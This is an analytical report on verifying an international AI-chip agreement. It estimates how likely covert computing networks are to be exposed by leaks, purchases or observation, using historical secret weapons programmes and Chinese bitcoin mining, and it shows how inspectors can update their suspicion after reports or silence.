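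Seven spies in 250,000 person-years is a rate of 28 per million person-years for the whole staff, about ten times the rate for Biopreparat. If insiders had been as willing to help Germany as the Soviet Union, the chance that none did would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The leak rate therefore depends on who would receive the secret as well as on who knows it. Refugees from Nazi Germany were unlikely to spy for it, but some of their colleagues trusted the Soviet government. An analyst should use a separate rate for each possible recipient, because an engineer who would never help a rival power might still talk to a neutral inspectorate.

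The leaks also reflected the Soviet Union's aim of building a bomb. It received about 10,000 pages of technical material, including designs and data on separating uranium. A verifier needs only an address and evidence that the work there breaks an agreement, which a technician could supply in a sentence.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret. His clue concerned the Manhattan Project's central scientists, and would have been the same however many sites the project had.

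### Iran from 2002 to 2009

Iran hid fewer large plants than the Soviet Union did, and there is no reliable public count of the people involved. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Arak was to make heavy water for a reactor, and Natanz, where construction had begun about two years earlier, was to enrich uranium. The group got the locations right but called Natanz a fuel factory. Independent analysts worked out its real purpose from satellite images that December.

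The group said its information came from its own sources inside Iran, but many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied it. The group wants to replace the Iranian government, and several of its later claims about secret sites have not held up. An inspectorate should therefore follow up a lead from an interested party but not treat it as confirmation.

The naming of two sites led to the discovery of several others. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003, and by November the agency had reported that Iran had concealed centrifuge work for 18 years, much longer than the plant at Natanz had stayed secret. Inspectors also uncovered undeclared research at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that was the centre of Iran's secret centrifuge development, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites Five Months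 After the 12-Day War*.

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about Fordow, a second enrichment plant inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced its existence, and American officials said their intelligence services had followed it for years. Iran says it began the plant in 2007. If so, the public learned of it after two years, and foreign governments knew earlier. The timing suggests that Iran knew the plant had been discovered and chose to speak first, as Iraq did after Hussein Kamel fled.

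Governments have not explained how they found Fordow. The New York Times reported in 2023, citing unnamed officials, that Britain had learned of it from Ali Reza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister. Iran had hanged Akbari for spying that January, and he had said he confessed under torture. If the report is right, a single person at the centre again revealed a site buried in a mountain.

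### What the strikes of 2025 show

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack. Albright and colleagues assess nine of the sites hit, of which five belonged to the civilian atomic energy organisation and four were linked to a military research body known as SPND. They report that IAEA inspectors had never visited three of the SPND sites, including its headquarters in Tehran. To hit so many sites within twelve days, the attackers clearly knew a great deal about the network, but the evidence for how they knew is much weaker.

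| Claim | Who makes it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| The strikes badly damaged Natanz, Fordow and Esfahan | Albright and colleagues, the IAEA | Well established above ground; partly inferred below it |
| A research centre near Karaj made materials for nuclear weapons | Israel's armed forces | A claim by a party to the war |
| Agents mapped the bedrooms of Iranian scientists | Israeli authorities | Consistent with the strikes, but unproven |
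| Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist, sold information on Natanz and Fordow | Iranian state television | A confession shown after his execution |

The last two claims come from *How Mossad's 'Foreign Legion' Breached Iran's Nuclear Program* (Taqi, 2025). Both governments had reasons to exaggerate. Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, benefits from appearing to be everywhere, and Iran's security services benefit from finding a culprit. Tom Warrick of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Taqi it is nearly impossible to know whether such accusations rest on evidence or create scapegoats.

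Israel did not need a new spy to find some of the targets. In 2018 it stole a large archive of past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran, and the documents named several of the old sites. Like a headquarters, the archive held information on many sites that otherwise had little to do with one another, so a single theft exposed them. IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles at three undeclared locations, which gave the archive independent support. The US Treasury had also publicly sanctioned the group behind the Karaj research centre in 2020. The strikes may therefore reflect two decades of accumulated knowledge more than a simultaneous penetration of every site.

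Even so, in November 2025 the IAEA still did not know precisely where to find a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared shortly before the war. Albright and colleagues think it is in the tunnels at Esfahan. Inspectors had also been unable to check about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A foreign intelligence service can thus penetrate several sites while inspectors lack basic facts about others, and a service that keeps its best sources secret may never give inspectors the information they need.

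### Hidden bitcoin mining in China

Bitcoin mining is the closest physical match for a network of small computing sites. Miners run specialised chips day and night, competing to add the next entry to bitcoin's public ledger and earn new coins. The machines draw steady power, give off heat and fit into almost any building. China began cracking down on mining in May 2021 and outlawed cryptocurrency transactions that September.

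The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates bitcoin miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to join mining pools, which combine the work of many machines. It put China's share of the world's bitcoin computing at about 75% in September 2019 and at zero in July and August 2021. The estimate then jumped to 22% in September 2021 and was 21% in January 2022. Nobody could have rebuilt that much capacity in a month. The centre concluded that many miners had probably kept working and hidden their location behind foreign servers until they felt safer.

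The figures are uncertain because they rest on pools that handled only about a third to two-fifths of the world's mining, and because miners can disguise their addresses. If they are roughly right, the hidden industry drew about 3 GW in early 2022, a fifth of the bitcoin network's total of around 15 GW and thirty times the power of the 100,000-chip example. Hashrate Index, a mining data service, still put China's share at about 14% in October 2025, making China the world's third-largest mining country.

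The search was serious. Inner Mongolia opened a tip line in May 2021 for reports of mining, and other provinces checked electricity use and raided premises. That autumn, the communications regulator in Jiangsu province reported 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining, about a fifth of them at public bodies, universities and companies. Together they used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 2.4 kilowatts per address. The smallest site in the computing example uses 100 kilowatts, so network records can reveal sites that would go undetected by satellites and electricity meters.

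Nobody has a good count of the sites or the people, but the number of addresses suggests many thousands of each. Discovery usually affected one operator at a time, because the miners were competitors without a common headquarters and a raid on one warehouse revealed little about the next. The sites in a state programme share a headquarters, supplier and budget, and it would be harder to hide those connections from the people at each site.

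The Chinese government controlled the grid, the networks and the police in the territory it searched, yet a large industry survived. Hidden AI sites would probably be harder to find, because a foreign inspectorate would have none of those powers and the state would be hiding the sites instead of hunting for them. However, some of the Chinese industry survived because it was tolerated. Some local officials had surplus electricity to sell, and enforcement appears to have softened in places such as Xinjiang. The 14% therefore includes operations the authorities chose to leave alone as well as those they missed.

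Miners have to send their results to a pool, so Cambridge could estimate how much mining capacity remained in China without finding any of the sites. A covert training network would have no public pool. For AI chips, the nearest equivalent is the earlier comparison of sales records with declared stocks.

### Comparing the five cases

| Programme | Sites | People | How long hidden, and from whom | What exposed it | What one disclosure revealed |
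|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq after 1981 | More than 30 | About 7,000, perhaps many more | 9 years, from nearly everyone | Defeat, inspections and defectors | The purpose of two magnet plants |
| Soviet biological weapons | 40 to 50 | About 65,000 | Over 14 years without confirmation, but suspected from 1979 | A defecting institute director | The outline of the civilian network |
| Manhattan Project | More than 30 | 129,000 at the peak | 3 years from Germany and Japan; little hidden from the Soviet Union | Volunteers and recruited spies | Bomb designs and plant data |
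| Iran, 2002 and 2009 | A few large plants, several workshops | No reliable count | About 2 years for Natanz and at most 2 for Fordow; 18 years for the centrifuge work | An opposition group, foreign intelligence and inspectors | Two sites, which led to others |
| Bitcoin mining in China | Probably thousands | Unknown | The total for months, single sites for up to years, from the authorities | Network and power records, tips, raids | Usually one site |

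The number of sites doesn't predict how soon these programmes were exposed. The Soviet network had more sites than Iran's programme, but it stayed secret much longer than the plants at Natanz and Fordow. The number of employees is no better a predictor, since the Manhattan Project had the most and was kept secret from Germany and Japan. Five cases can't prove that the number of sites makes no difference, because the programmes differed in other ways too. For example, foreign governments watched Iran closely, its plants were large, and it bought from a supplier that Western intelligence had penetrated.

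The number of sites does help explain how much stayed hidden after the first disclosure. Pasechnik could describe the institutes he dealt with but could not expose the military laboratories, and a raid on one bitcoin miner left the others running. How much an insider knew about the network mattered more than the number of sites. In the Soviet case, in Iraq in 1995 and perhaps at Fordow, a senior insider made the key disclosure, and no guard or driver at an outlying site exposed the whole of any state programme. This fits the earlier view that central staff account for much of the risk, though it may be partly because intelligence services and historians remember a director's defection more readily than an electrician's remark.

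### Secret nuclear programmes as a group

How a secret ended affects whether it becomes famous, so these well-known cases are a biased sample. A wider list of cases reduces that bias. Vipin Narang's *Seeking the Bomb* (2022) sorts the states that pursued nuclear weapons by strategy. Of the states he calls hiders, which tried to finish a weapon before anyone discovered the work, only South Africa succeeded.

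The next table lists six of the best-known secret weapons programmes. The start dates are approximate because historians disagree about when a research programme became a weapons programme. The end dates mark when another government or inspectors had good evidence of the programme.

| State | Secret work began | Good evidence abroad | Years | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1974 | 1977 | 3 | Satellite images of a test site |
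| Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Photographs from inside a reactor building |
| Libya, renewed effort | 1995 | 2003 | 8 | Penetration of its supplier |
| Taiwan | 1967 | 1976 | 9 | Inspections and American intelligence |
| Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | War and inspections |
| Iran | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | Disclosure of Natanz and Arak |

Six exposures in 52 years is a rate of about 12% a year, or roughly a one-in-five chance within two years. That is close to the top of the earlier range of 6% to 21% for a thousand guarded sites at the middle leak rate. The agreement is partly luck, because the historical figure covers every means of discovery and the earlier one covers only exposure by people who talk. The historical figure is still a useful starting point. Most known hiders were found out, but usually after many years, and a covert training run could finish in two.

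The programme with more sites was not discovered sooner here either. Syria concentrated on one reactor and kept it secret for about six years, while Iran had several facilities and kept its programme secret for nearly three times as long.

Narang's list reduces selection bias but does not remove it. Some states may have hidden a small programme and abandoned it without leaving a record, which would make the true rate lower. Intelligence services may also have known of some programmes earlier than the dates in the table, which would make the true rate higher. For example, the United States pressed Taiwan to stop its programme in the 1970s and later learned of renewed work from Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear institute who had been reporting to the CIA for years. The public heard about him only after he left for America in 1988.

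South Africa's nuclear weapons programme succeeded without staying secret. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, the United States confirmed it, and foreign pressure led South Africa to abandon the test. It then built six bombs, dismantled them, and announced in 1993 that they had existed.

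## Working out the estimate and revising it after a report or silence

The estimate starts with leaks by staff because that part of the risk grows most clearly with the number of sites. In the middle staffing estimate, about 200 central staff and equipment specialists are informed, and each small site has a crew of five. If one crew member in ten is informed, which is within the earlier range of 2% to 20%, every hundred sites add 50 informed people. Each cell in the table gives the chance of at least one leak that exposes the programme over one, two and five years.

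| Sites | Informed persons | Low rate (4 per million) | Middle rate (100 per million) | High rate (1,000 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% | 2%, 4%, 10% | 18%, 33%, 63% |
| 10 | 205 | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% | 2%, 4%, 10% | 19%, 34%, 64% |
| 100 | 250 | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% | 2%, 5%, 12% | 22%, 39%, 71% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.3%, 0.6%, 1.4% | 7%, 13%, 30% | 50%, 75%, 97% |
| 1,000, everyone informed | 16,200 | 6%, 12%, 28% | 80%, 96%, over 99% | Over 99% throughout |

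The last row uses the headcount from the earlier worked example, which treated every employee as informed. That headcount gives a thousand sites a 96% chance of a leak over two years at the middle rate and 12% at the low rate. The row above is more realistic.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from a thousand sites, 700 informed persons, two years and the middle rate, which give an estimate of 13%. Each row changes only one input.

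| Input | Range | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | 4 to 1,000 per million | 0.6% to 75% |
| Length of the programme | 1 to 5 years | 7% to 30% |
| Share of site crews who are informed | 2% to 20% | 6% to 21% |
| Central staff | 50 to 500 | 11% to 19% |
| Number of sites | 1 to 1,000 | 4% to 13% |

The leak rate affects the estimate far more than anything else. Its range covers a factor of 250, while no other row changes the expected number of leaks by more than a factor of five. An analyst with a month to improve the estimate should therefore spend it studying how loyal, frightened and isolated the state's staff are, which would help more than a better count of sites.

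Nobody knows the leak rate, so a single estimate has to average over the possible rates. Iraq's silence slightly favours the low rate over the middle one, and the high rate fits few state programmes. Weights of 45% on the low rate, 45% on the middle and 10% on the high are a reasonable reading of that evidence, though another analyst could easily choose differently. With these weights, the chance of a leak within two years is 5% for one site, 5% for ten, 6% for a hundred and 14% for a thousand. More than half of each figure comes from the 10% chance that the state is unusually leaky.

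### Adding purchases and outside observation

Unlike outside observation, which is a separate channel, a purchase record usually produces only a lead. The earlier formula gave a 25% chance of a lead from central purchases. For a thousand sites, this rises to 32% if each site's paperwork has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a lead. If one in five of these leads ends with a confirmed site (a guess, since purchase records seldom give an address), the chance of exposure through purchases is 5% to 6%.

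The earlier example used an 80% chance that outside observation would find a single 100 MW site. Iraq's magnet plant at Tarmiya suggests that this is too high, so the figure here is 60%. A state might also avoid the public grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW and note that some naval reactors already produce that much, so covert generation may be possible. The figures for smaller sites are unchanged.

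The table gives the chance that each channel exposes at least one site within two years.

| Sites | Leaks by staff | Purchases | Outside observation | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 60% | 64% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 40% | 46% |
| 100 | 6% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 6% | 1% | 20% |

On these figures, dispersal helps the state. Going from one site to a thousand nearly triples the chance of a leak, but the state gains much more from having sites that are invisible from outside. The earlier worked example gave the opposite result, with a thousand sites as the most exposed arrangement, because it counted every guard as an informed person and used the middle leak rate throughout.

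The estimate is much less certain for many small sites than for one large site. The total chance of exposure for a single site is 62% at the low leak rate and 75% at the high one, so an analyst who misjudges the staff's loyalty still gets roughly the right result. For a thousand sites, it is 8% at the low rate and 77% at the high one. Dispersing therefore makes exposure much less likely only if the state can trust its staff; otherwise, a thousand sites would be about as exposed as one.

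Two other assumptions could change the 20% estimate. If half of all purchase leads ended with a confirmed site, the estimate for a thousand sites would be 28%. The table also leaves out recruitment by foreign intelligence services. If they had a 1 in 20 chance each year of recruiting someone useful, the invented figure used earlier, the total would also rise from 20% to 28%. The historical rate for secret nuclear programmes, which includes recruitment, is similar at about one exposure in five within two years, but six cases are too few to confirm the estimate precisely.

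Multiplying the channels together treats them as independent, and they overlap in at least three ways:

- A supplier's employee who hands over an invoice is both a leak and a purchase record. An analyst who counts that person in both columns makes the total too high.
- The same security service may keep staff quiet and check what suppliers write down. Success in one channel then tends to come with success in the other, which also makes the total too high.
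- A tip tells analysts which building to photograph, and checking one address is far easier than searching a country. Ignoring this makes the total too low.

The first two errors and the third pull in opposite directions, and there is no evidence on which is larger.

### Published estimates of what could stay hidden

No published work gives a chance of exposure for each number of sites, but two estimates address how much a state could hide. The more recent is from *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI chips jointly, and the group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in the discussion of *Plan A*, assumes that China begins a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal and that the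 United States makes a competent effort to stop it. Under these assumptions, it estimates with 80% confidence that China would get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation".

At today's scale, the example programme falls within that range, which runs from 20,000 to 280,000 of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The scenario has about 200 million by the start of 2029, which would raise the range to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. Hiding 100,000 would then be easier, since that is below even the group's most pessimistic figure for the cheater. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) simplifies the estimate to 98.5% of chips found and 1.5% hidden. The 1.5% is just above the upper end of the 80% range, so it is closer to a cautious planning figure than to a best guess.

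The range doesn't measure how likely exposure is. Strong suspicion is possible without unambiguous evidence, and a reply in the same discussion describes the median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents as "before accounting for detection". The group hopes that later technology, such as reliable lie detectors, would help expose what the first search missed. Lie detectors would be most useful against a programme that many people know about, because they depend on testing people. AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

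In 2005 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, tried to put bounds on hidden nuclear stocks. Their *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* starts from the errors in a country's own accounts, which it puts at no less than 2% for plutonium and 4% for highly enriched uranium. It estimates that, without statistical checks detecting it, Russia and the United States could each hide enough material for several hundred weapons, Britain, France and China enough for one or two dozen, and Pakistan, Israel and India enough for one or two at most.

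These limits are smaller than the accounting errors. Suppose a state has 100 tons of material and inspectors can estimate that amount to within 2 tons with 95% confidence. If the state hides 0.4 tons, its declared total will still fall within the inspectors' margin 94% of the time. If it hides 2 tons, that chance drops to one half. A state that wants to be confident of escaping detection can therefore hide only an amount equal to about a fifth of the margin.

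The same arithmetic works for chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. If inspectors could estimate the world's stock to within a million, with 95% confidence, the statistical check would raise an alarm in 4% of cases where a state had hidden 100,000 chips and in 2.5% of cases where it had hidden none. To have an even chance of noticing 100,000 missing chips, inspectors would need a margin of error of about 100,000, or 0.5% of the world's stock.

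South Africa shows how much cooperation it takes to get a small margin of uncertainty. It had made six bombs, and after giving them up it wanted to be believed. It gave inspectors production records, a list of the people involved and access to any relevant place. The inspectors then got the uncertainty below 25 kilograms, roughly 5% of the country's declared uranium.

The National Academies stress that other sources make the real chance of detection higher than these statistics suggest, and they call human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden store. They expect human intelligence to work better against secret production than against hidden stocks, because production involves many more people. South Africa's weapons programme employed about 1,000 people in total and never more than 300 at once. Chips differ from warheads because they need power, cooling and repairs while they are training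 a model. A stored chip needs nobody, so a state that keeps its chips switched off would be much harder to expose than one that uses them.

Any such estimate will also go out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) compare the ability to hide nuclear work with the ability to detect it. They expect the tools for hiding to improve steadily and detection to improve in jumps, usually after a crisis such as the discovery of Iraq's programme. Their index starts at 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, but they offer it as a way to structure an argument, so the 30-point gap can't be turned into a probability. The changes they expect are still a good reason to recalculate every year or two.

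### What one report changes

The estimates so far assume that a programme exists. A verifier instead has to use the reports, or the lack of them, to work out whether there is one.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a state is running a covert network. If it is, there is a 60% chance that someone will report it within the year. If it isn't, there is still a 30% chance of a report, because people make mistakes, bear grudges or want money. Out of 100 such states, 20 have a network and 12 of those are reported. Of the 80 without one, 24 are also reported. Since 12 of the 36 reported states have a network, a report raises the analyst's estimate from 20% to 33%.

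Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer with less work if the analyst uses odds:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of a report if guilty / chance of a report if innocent)

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 60/30, or 2, gives odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence changes the odds.

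Cutting false reports increases how much a report raises the probability by more than attracting extra true ones does. If an outreach campaign raised the chance of a true report from 60% to 90%, a report would bring the probability to 43%. If better screening halved the rate of false reports to 15%, the same report would bring it to 50%. The rewards discussed earlier may increase both true and false reports, since money attracts insiders as well as people who make up reports.

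The result depends just as much on the starting probability. If a trusted state has a 2% chance of cheating, the same report raises that to only 4%. The National Academies make this point about nuclear accounts, where a small discrepancy greatly strengthens the case against a state that was already behaving suspiciously. Two honest analysts who start with different probabilities can therefore read the same report and disagree about whether to act.

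Who reports also affects the ratio. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers it studied worked for the organisation at fault and at least 87% had a moral motive. Only 13% sought anonymity, although most suffered retaliation. Inspectors can question a named employee further and check that the person worked there. Someone in a closed state would have far more reason to stay anonymous, and an anonymous report should get a lower ratio until other evidence supports it.

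### What silence changes

In the same example, there is no report on 8 of the 20 guilty states and 56 of the 80 innocent ones. A state with no report therefore has an 8 in 64, or 12.5%, chance of being guilty. Silence is reassuring only because in this example a true report is quite likely.

The two-year estimates are less reassuring for dispersed networks. For each case, the next table starts from a 20% chance that the programme exists and gives the updated chance after two years without a confirmed site.

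| Suspected programme | Chance of exposure if it exists | Probability after two silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site | 64% | 8% |
| 10 sites | 46% | 12% |
| 100 or 1,000 sites | 20% | 17% |
| 1,000 sites, low leak rate | 8% | 19% |

Two years of silence more than halve the suspicion of one large hidden site but barely lower the suspicion of a thousand small ones. If the 20% was split evenly between the two possibilities, silence would lower the total to about 13%, with 9 points for the small sites and 4 for the large one. The analyst should then be looking more for small sites than for a large one.

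Each further year of silence is also weaker evidence against a programme than the last. If a thousand-site programme exists and nobody has talked for two years, its staff are probably more loyal than the analyst first assumed. The weight on the high leak rate falls from 10% to 3%, and the chance of a leak in the following two years drops from 14% to 8%. An analyst who kept applying the original 14% would become confident too quickly that no programme existed.

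None of this applies if nobody could have received a report. Before 1991 the IAEA had no practice of looking for undeclared sites, so the lack of reports about Iraq's magnets was weak evidence that Iraq had none. A verifier should note when a reporting channel opened, whether people in the suspected state know about it and whether it has ever produced a genuine report from there. Until a channel is open, known and proven in this way, silence should barely change the estimate.

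### The informant called Curveball

The best-known false report about a secret weapons programme also concerned Iraq. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer later code-named Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries, and American military intelligence received almost 100 reports based on his claims. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group later found no sign of the laboratories, and in 2011 Janabi told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

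A hundred reports from one man count as one piece of evidence. An analyst who gave each report a likelihood ratio of 2 and treated only seven of them as independent would raise the probability from 20% to 97%. The three other human sources Powell cited made the claim seem well supported, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator.

Analysts also had a physical check on Curveball's account but explained away the result. The American commission that reviewed the failure found in 2005 that satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the lorries used. Analysts thought the wall might be a deception, and they had some reason to, since Iraq had deceived inspectors throughout 1991. But if analysts count matching images as support for a report and dismiss conflicting ones as deception, no image can count against the report.

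Britain's inquiry, the Butler review, came out in July 2004 and reached similar conclusions about human sources. It found that Curveball's reports on biological agents, which came through a friendly intelligence service, were seriously flawed. By then the Secret Intelligence Service had withdrawn one main source's reports as unreliable and had doubts about others. Two main sources were still considered reliable, and their reports had been less alarming than the rest. The review also criticised the government's published dossier for relying on the intelligence more than was justified. Scher cites the review when he suggests that agencies could search for covert AI projects with the methods they once used on weapons programmes. The review's criticisms of those methods would apply to that search too.

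Curveball was only one of several grounds for the war, so his lies can't account for its whole cost. A famous false report also makes the next true one harder for a verifier to believe. If analysts came to think that a report would appear about an innocent state 50% of the time rather than 30%, a new report would raise their suspicion from 20% to only 23%.

### Corroborating a lead

Corroborating a report means finding evidence that would probably look different if the report were false. Inspectors first need to establish how the source could know what they claim. A guard can describe one building. A finance officer may know who pays for forty without having seen any of them. If a guard offers a list of forty addresses, it probably came from someone else, and the inspectors need to find out who.

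Details that somebody else can check come next, such as the date of a delivery, the size of a transformer or the firm that installed the cooling. Say an informant's report has raised the chance that a particular rented unit is a covert site to 33%, and the electricity company's records show a flat load of 100 kW day and night. If 90% of real sites but only 10% of wrongly reported buildings would show such a load, the probability rises to 82%. If the records show an ordinary daytime load instead, it falls to about 5%. The test is valuable because either result would change the analyst's mind.

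The electricity record is weaker evidence in a district full of cold stores. If 30% of wrongly suspected buildings had a flat load, the same record would raise the probability to only 60%. Small sites usually have this problem, so corroboration will often have to come from purchases or people. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies search financial records for chip rentals and hiring, and interview researchers and people close to them. A payment from a known front company to the unit's landlord would be much stronger evidence than the electricity bill.

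Two sources support each other only if neither got the story from the other or from the same third person. In the original example, a second independent report would raise the probability from 33% to 50%, but one that repeated the first would leave it at 33%. Independence is hard to check because intelligence services hide their sources even from allies, so two governments may unknowingly be relying on the same person. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body in their draft agreement to depend mainly on the parties for key intelligence. It would need at least enough information about each source to tell whether two reports share an origin.

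Inspectors can also increase the number of sources. The National Academies suggest confidential interviews with people likely to know about a violation, and national laws that forbid taking part in one, require people to report it and protect those who report. A cheating state would ignore such laws, but its staff would at least have heard that the work was illegal. Scher and colleagues add that people on a secret AI project may fear what they are building.

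### When to ask for a challenge inspection

A challenge inspection can be justified even when a covert site is unlikely. If missing a real site would do ten times as much harm as a fruitless visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The 33% probability after an uncorroborated report is well above that threshold. Punishing a state requires a much higher probability. If punishing an innocent state is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go unpunished for the time being, the threshold is 90%.

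The failure in 2003 came partly from confusing these two thresholds. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active weapons programme. They left in March because the invasion was about to begin. The intelligence was good enough to justify inspections, which were the proper way to find out whether anything more was justified.

The draft agreement allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in one state, so a lead must be more probable to justify a visit than it would if visits were unlimited. Twenty visits on leads at 33% would confirm about seven sites, while twenty on leads at 82% would confirm about sixteen. Checking records first more than doubles the yield, but it takes time, and a training run could finish before the check does. A lead about a site that is about to close, or from a source who may soon be arrested, deserves an earlier visit than its probability alone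 would suggest.

Inspectors should decide before a visit what would count against the report. Suppose the report has an 82% chance of being right, and the state has a one-in-five chance of clearing out a real site before the inspectors get in. Finding the building empty would then lower the probability to 48%, which justifies further investigation but not an accusation. Heavy power cables and cooling pipes are harder to remove than servers. If those are missing too, the report was probably wrong, and the inspectors should treat it as wrong unless they find new evidence.

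### Why one small site may not be enough, and when to visit several

The National Academies regard the discovery of a single undeclared nuclear warhead or container of nuclear material as a violation in itself, unless the state can promptly explain it. Private firms own chips, unlike warheads, and smugglers already trade chips in small lots, so an undeclared unit with 100 H100-equivalents might turn up in a state that is keeping its word.

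How strongly one such unit points to a state network depends on how common private violations are. If inspectors would find one 60% of the time when the state is running a network, and 40% of the time when only smugglers are at work, finding one raises the probability of a state network from 33% to 43%. Links to the state are stronger evidence than the chips themselves. If the unit's rent came from an account that also paid for other suspected units, and this was ten times as likely under a state programme as with smugglers alone, the probability would rise from 43% to 88%. Inspectors who confirm a small site should therefore copy its leases, payment records and equipment serial numbers before debating who is responsible.

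Other sites can also disappear while that argument goes on, because the first visit warns the rest of the network and a small site's servers fit in one lorry. If inspectors have ten addresses, each with an independent 60% chance of being real, and visit them all at the same hour, they would confirm six on average. They would have an 83% chance of confirming at least five, enough to point to a programme. If they visit the addresses one after another, they might confirm only the first.

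Ten simultaneous visits would use half the annual allowance and need ten teams ready at once. They are also riskier when every address comes from the same informant, because the addresses are then likely to be all right or all wrong. There may be a 40% chance that all ten visits find nothing. In that case it would be better to enter one or two of the buildings first while observers watch the exits of the others, if the agreement allows that, and to send in the remaining teams as soon as one team finds racks.
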